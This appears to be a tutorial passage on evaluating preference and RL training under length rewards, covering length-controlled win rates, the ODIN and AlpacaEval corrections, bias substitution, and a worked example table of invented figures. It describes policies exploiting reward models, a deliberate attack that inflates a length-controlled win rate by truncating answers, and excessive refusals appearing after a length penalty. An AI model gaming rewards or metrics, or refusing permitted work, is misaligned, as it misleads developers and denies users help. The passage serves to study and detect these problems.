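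The developer should plot accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard problems, since gains on easy problems can cancel losses on hard ones in the average. The developer can sort the problems by how often the starting policy solves them, but should then measure the starting accuracy again with new samples. A problem that the policy failed 16 times in a row may have a true success rate of 5%, so accuracy on a group of problems chosen because the policy failed them will seem to improve even without training.

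These curves should come from a fixed set of held-out problems. Many GRPO runs, including the GDPO experiments, use dynamic sampling, which usually drops prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward. The mix of problems in the training batches therefore changes as the policy improves, which makes their average correctness hard to interpret.

When the hard objective is a reward model's score, the score can rise because the policy is exploiting the reward model, so a second judge or human readers have to check a sample of responses from time to time. A control run with the same data and response limit but without the easy reward is also worthwhile, because the combined run's curves can't show how far the hard reward would have risen by itself.

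### Comparing models at the same length

After training, a judge with verbosity bias may prefer the new model simply because it writes more, and a judge that dislikes padding may prefer it because it writes less. Comparing answers of similar length reduces this problem. The non-length reward gain does this for reward scores, and *ODIN* does it for a judge's verdicts with the win score

50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

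If a model wins 150 of 300 comparisons with the starting model, loses 90 and ties 60, its win score is 70. A score of 50 means the two models are equally good.

The developer trains several versions of each method with different settings, plots win score against average length, and compares the Pareto fronts. A single run per method isn't enough, because two runs with different KL penalties could be two points on the same front. In the *ODIN* experiments, a stronger penalty limited the growth in length but also lowered the win score. For mathematics, accuracy replaces the win score.

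The result can depend on how the policies are compared. Policies trained with ODIN's quality head outperformed policies trained with an ordinary reward model when their responses were the same length. Bu and colleagues later reimplemented ODIN, and their policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that Bu and colleagues compared the policies after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261. Different preference data may also have contributed to the different results.

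A developer with only two models can sample several answers per prompt from each and compare pairs of similar length. Borisov and colleagues describe AdapAlpaca, a benchmark built on this idea that matches the reference answer's length to that of the tested answer. But the pairs may be unrepresentative if only one model's longest answers overlap in length with the other's shortest.

Matching also discards some real differences. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into a part independent of length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. A model that gives more useful information in longer answers loses that advantage when the lengths are equal, so the developer should also report the ordinary win rate.

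For requests that need only a few words, the excess-length benchmark by Borisov and colleagues is a better standard than equal length. It takes the median excess over the minimum length in each of three categories: unclear messages, short factual questions and one-line coding tasks. An answer shorter than the minimum counts as zero excess, so a wrong one-word answer gets a perfect score. Correctness therefore needs a separate check here as well.

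### Length-controlled win rates

A statistical adjustment can replace matching. AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions, on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Its original win rate was easy to raise by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

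P(judge prefers model m) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The third term accounts for instruction x being harder for one model than for the other.

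The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term:

100 · average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

For example, a model might have a strength term of −0.4 and φ = 1. If we ignore the instruction term, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term adds tanh(1), or 0.76. The predicted win rate is then σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term it would be σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model is predicted to win more than half of these comparisons only because its answers are longer.

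Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rate for each kind of prompt before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
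| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The correction removes the effect of the prompt almost completely for Mixtral but only partly for Claude. Some of the remaining effect may be a real difference in quality, since an answer can be too concise.

The correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to data, which allowed some developers to overfit to the leaderboard.

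The regression has two weaknesses that matter particularly for a policy trained on length. It estimates φ from variation between instructions, so if a policy pads every answer by about the same amount, there is little variation, and the regression may attribute the effect of the padding to the model's general strength. Conversely, if a policy gives short, poor answers to the instructions that are hard for it, the regression may attribute the poor results to shortness and predict that the model would do well with longer answers.

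Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the second weakness with a deliberate attack. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had an original win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. A policy that abandons hard questions could benefit in the same way without anyone intending an attack, so the developer should always report average length and the original win rate next to the length-controlled rate.

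Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate, including Lamparth and colleagues in 2026 and several of the studies they surveyed. They also cite a result by Yuan and colleagues in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The standard opponent, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, is now weak, and a strong model may beat it too often for the score to distinguish good versions from better ones. The starting model is a more informative opponent for checking a training run. The instruction term needs verdicts on many models, so a developer who has only a few may have to leave it out and accept less precise estimates.

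No single measure has replaced it, but the same idea has spread to human votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression behind the site's rankings. It divides the difference between two responses' lengths by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between responses of 500 and 520 (0.02). Length had the largest effect of the four features. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o-mini below most leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially.

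The site, by then called LMArena and now called Arena, added a similar control for sentiment because newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Collecting its votes is too slow and expensive to do for every training run, but a developer can add the same features to a regression on an LLM judge's verdicts. Both analyses are observational, so if longer answers tend to be better for a reason the regression omits, such as including an explanation the reader needed, controlling for length removes that benefit along with the bias.

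### When a length penalty makes something else worse

A model can pass all of these length checks because the policy has begun to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution: removing one bias from a reward pushes the policy towards another. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts. The reward was

R(x, y) − λ · tokens / 100

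where R is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models in the earlier tests. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8 and trained four times with each, with a different random seed every time. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four rollouts per prompt and at most 256 tokens per response.

They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered in their own words. The models also stated the probability that each TriviaQA answer was right.

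| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The last row gives the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

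The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions was 15 percentage points lower at λ = 8 than at λ = 0, while its stated confidence was slightly higher. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the difference. To test for sycophancy, Lamparth and colleagues also asked the models whether they were sure of their answers. The share of correct answers that the models then abandoned did not change significantly.

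A length penalty may discourage hedging. Earlier work found that models write more when they are uncertain and that reward models give confident statements higher scores. A short, confident answer therefore avoids the penalty and scores well on the reward model, whether or not it is correct.

The experiment gives good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, and weaker evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and about four fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy, which greater confidence does not explain by itself. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence was driving the policy, and they did not count refusals. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The changes at λ = 4 are in the same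 direction, but four seeds are too few to establish them.

Some support comes from larger models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Miao and colleagues used a similar penalty with PPO on three models of seven or eight billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the excessive refusals but did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

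### Why a fixed set of responses cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by looking at how it scores a fixed set of responses. This doesn't show which responses a policy will move towards when it trains on the corrected scores, because that depends on what the starting policy tends to write.

Lamparth and colleagues prove the point in a simple setting where each response has three numerical features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length. If the features of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

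change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

where cov is the covariance in the starting policy's responses and β is the KL coefficient. Here are two possible starting policies, with β = 1:

| Starting policy | cov(length, confidence) | cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
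| B | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With policy A, long answers tend to be worse, and the correction improves quality without affecting confidence. With policy B, long answers tend to be better and more cautious, and the correction lowers quality and makes the policy more confident. The reward model, the correction and the fixed set are the same for both policies, so every test on that set gives the same result for A and B. More measurements of the same responses can't distinguish the two cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of each response.

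This result shows that such tests can fail completely, but not how often. They do have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on a benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of PPO and 0.75 with those of best-of-N selection. A fixed test is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad reward models, but passing one is weak evidence that a bias is gone.

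Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves all score differences, every ranking stays the same, but the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward. Comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction reveals such a change.

A second theorem states that a developer can distinguish a removed bias from a moved one by measuring true quality and the other unwanted features in responses from two policies, one trained with the correction and one without. This follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes:

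| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

True quality is rarely measurable in open-ended chat, and the developer has to decide in advance which features to track. A clean result rules out substitution only among those features. A developer who measures confidence, sycophancy and formatting could still miss that the policy has learned to invent supporting details. Averages can also hide changes, for example when a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

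### What published corrections leave unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the methods with best-of-N selection. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on the policy's quality.

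Many of the twelve corrections probably improved their policies on balance, and a developer may accept a small side effect in return. But none of the 30 works measured the confidence expressed in the trained policy's responses, which is the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment, so their results can't show how common that problem is.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting policies, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses. Quality should be judged independently of the reward model, since a judge with the same preferences would give high scores to the same faults. If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If quality improves with a weaker version, the original correction was too strong. If it does not improve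 at any strength, the correction is probably removing useful information.

The direct evidence for bias substitution after a length penalty is one experiment with a small model, a single reward model and one set of training prompts. That is too little to predict the outcome of another run, but checking for it takes little compute compared with training. Three checks would cover the side effects reported so far: a few hundred factual questions for which the model states its confidence, a few hundred harmless requests that it might refuse, and a follow-up asking whether it is sure.

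### Reading a results table

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics with two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A control run uses only the correctness reward. The test set has 1,000 easy, 600 medium and 400 hard problems, and all figures are invented.

| | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and length |
|---|---|---|---|
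| Correctness reward | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Length reward | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Total | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Average tokens | 6,200 | 5,100 | 1,900 |
| Accuracy, easy problems | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy, medium problems | 40% | 55% | 46% |
| Accuracy, hard problems | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| Accuracy, factual questions | 52% | 52% | 45% |
| Stated confidence, factual questions | 74% | 75% | 80% |
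| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Training with both rewards raised the total reward by 0.73, but 0.68 of that came from the length reward. Overall accuracy improved by five points, but accuracy on hard problems fell from 15% to 8%, which the developer would see only by splitting the results by difficulty. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 2.2 points with one answer for each of 400 hard problems.

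Accuracy on the medium problems was also lower than in the control run. It rose from 40% to 46% with the length reward, but reached 55% without it. The control model's answers are much longer, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether the developer gave up more accuracy than necessary to get short answers. The developer could test this by asking the control model for short answers and comparing the two models at about 1,900 tokens. If the control model is still more accurate, the trained model lost more accuracy than short answers require. If it is not, the loss may simply be due to the answers being so short.

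Accuracy on the factual questions, which were not part of training, fell by seven points, while stated confidence rose by six. Neither changed much in the control run, which suggests that the length reward caused both changes, though the developer needs to run more seeds to be sure. The refusal rate did not change, but training may have had other side effects.

A developer who wanted shorter answers without losing accuracy on hard problems should reject this model. A sensible next run would give the length reward only for correct answers and allow more tokens on hard problems. The next evaluation should also include the factual questions, because neither change rewards accuracy or caution outside mathematics.
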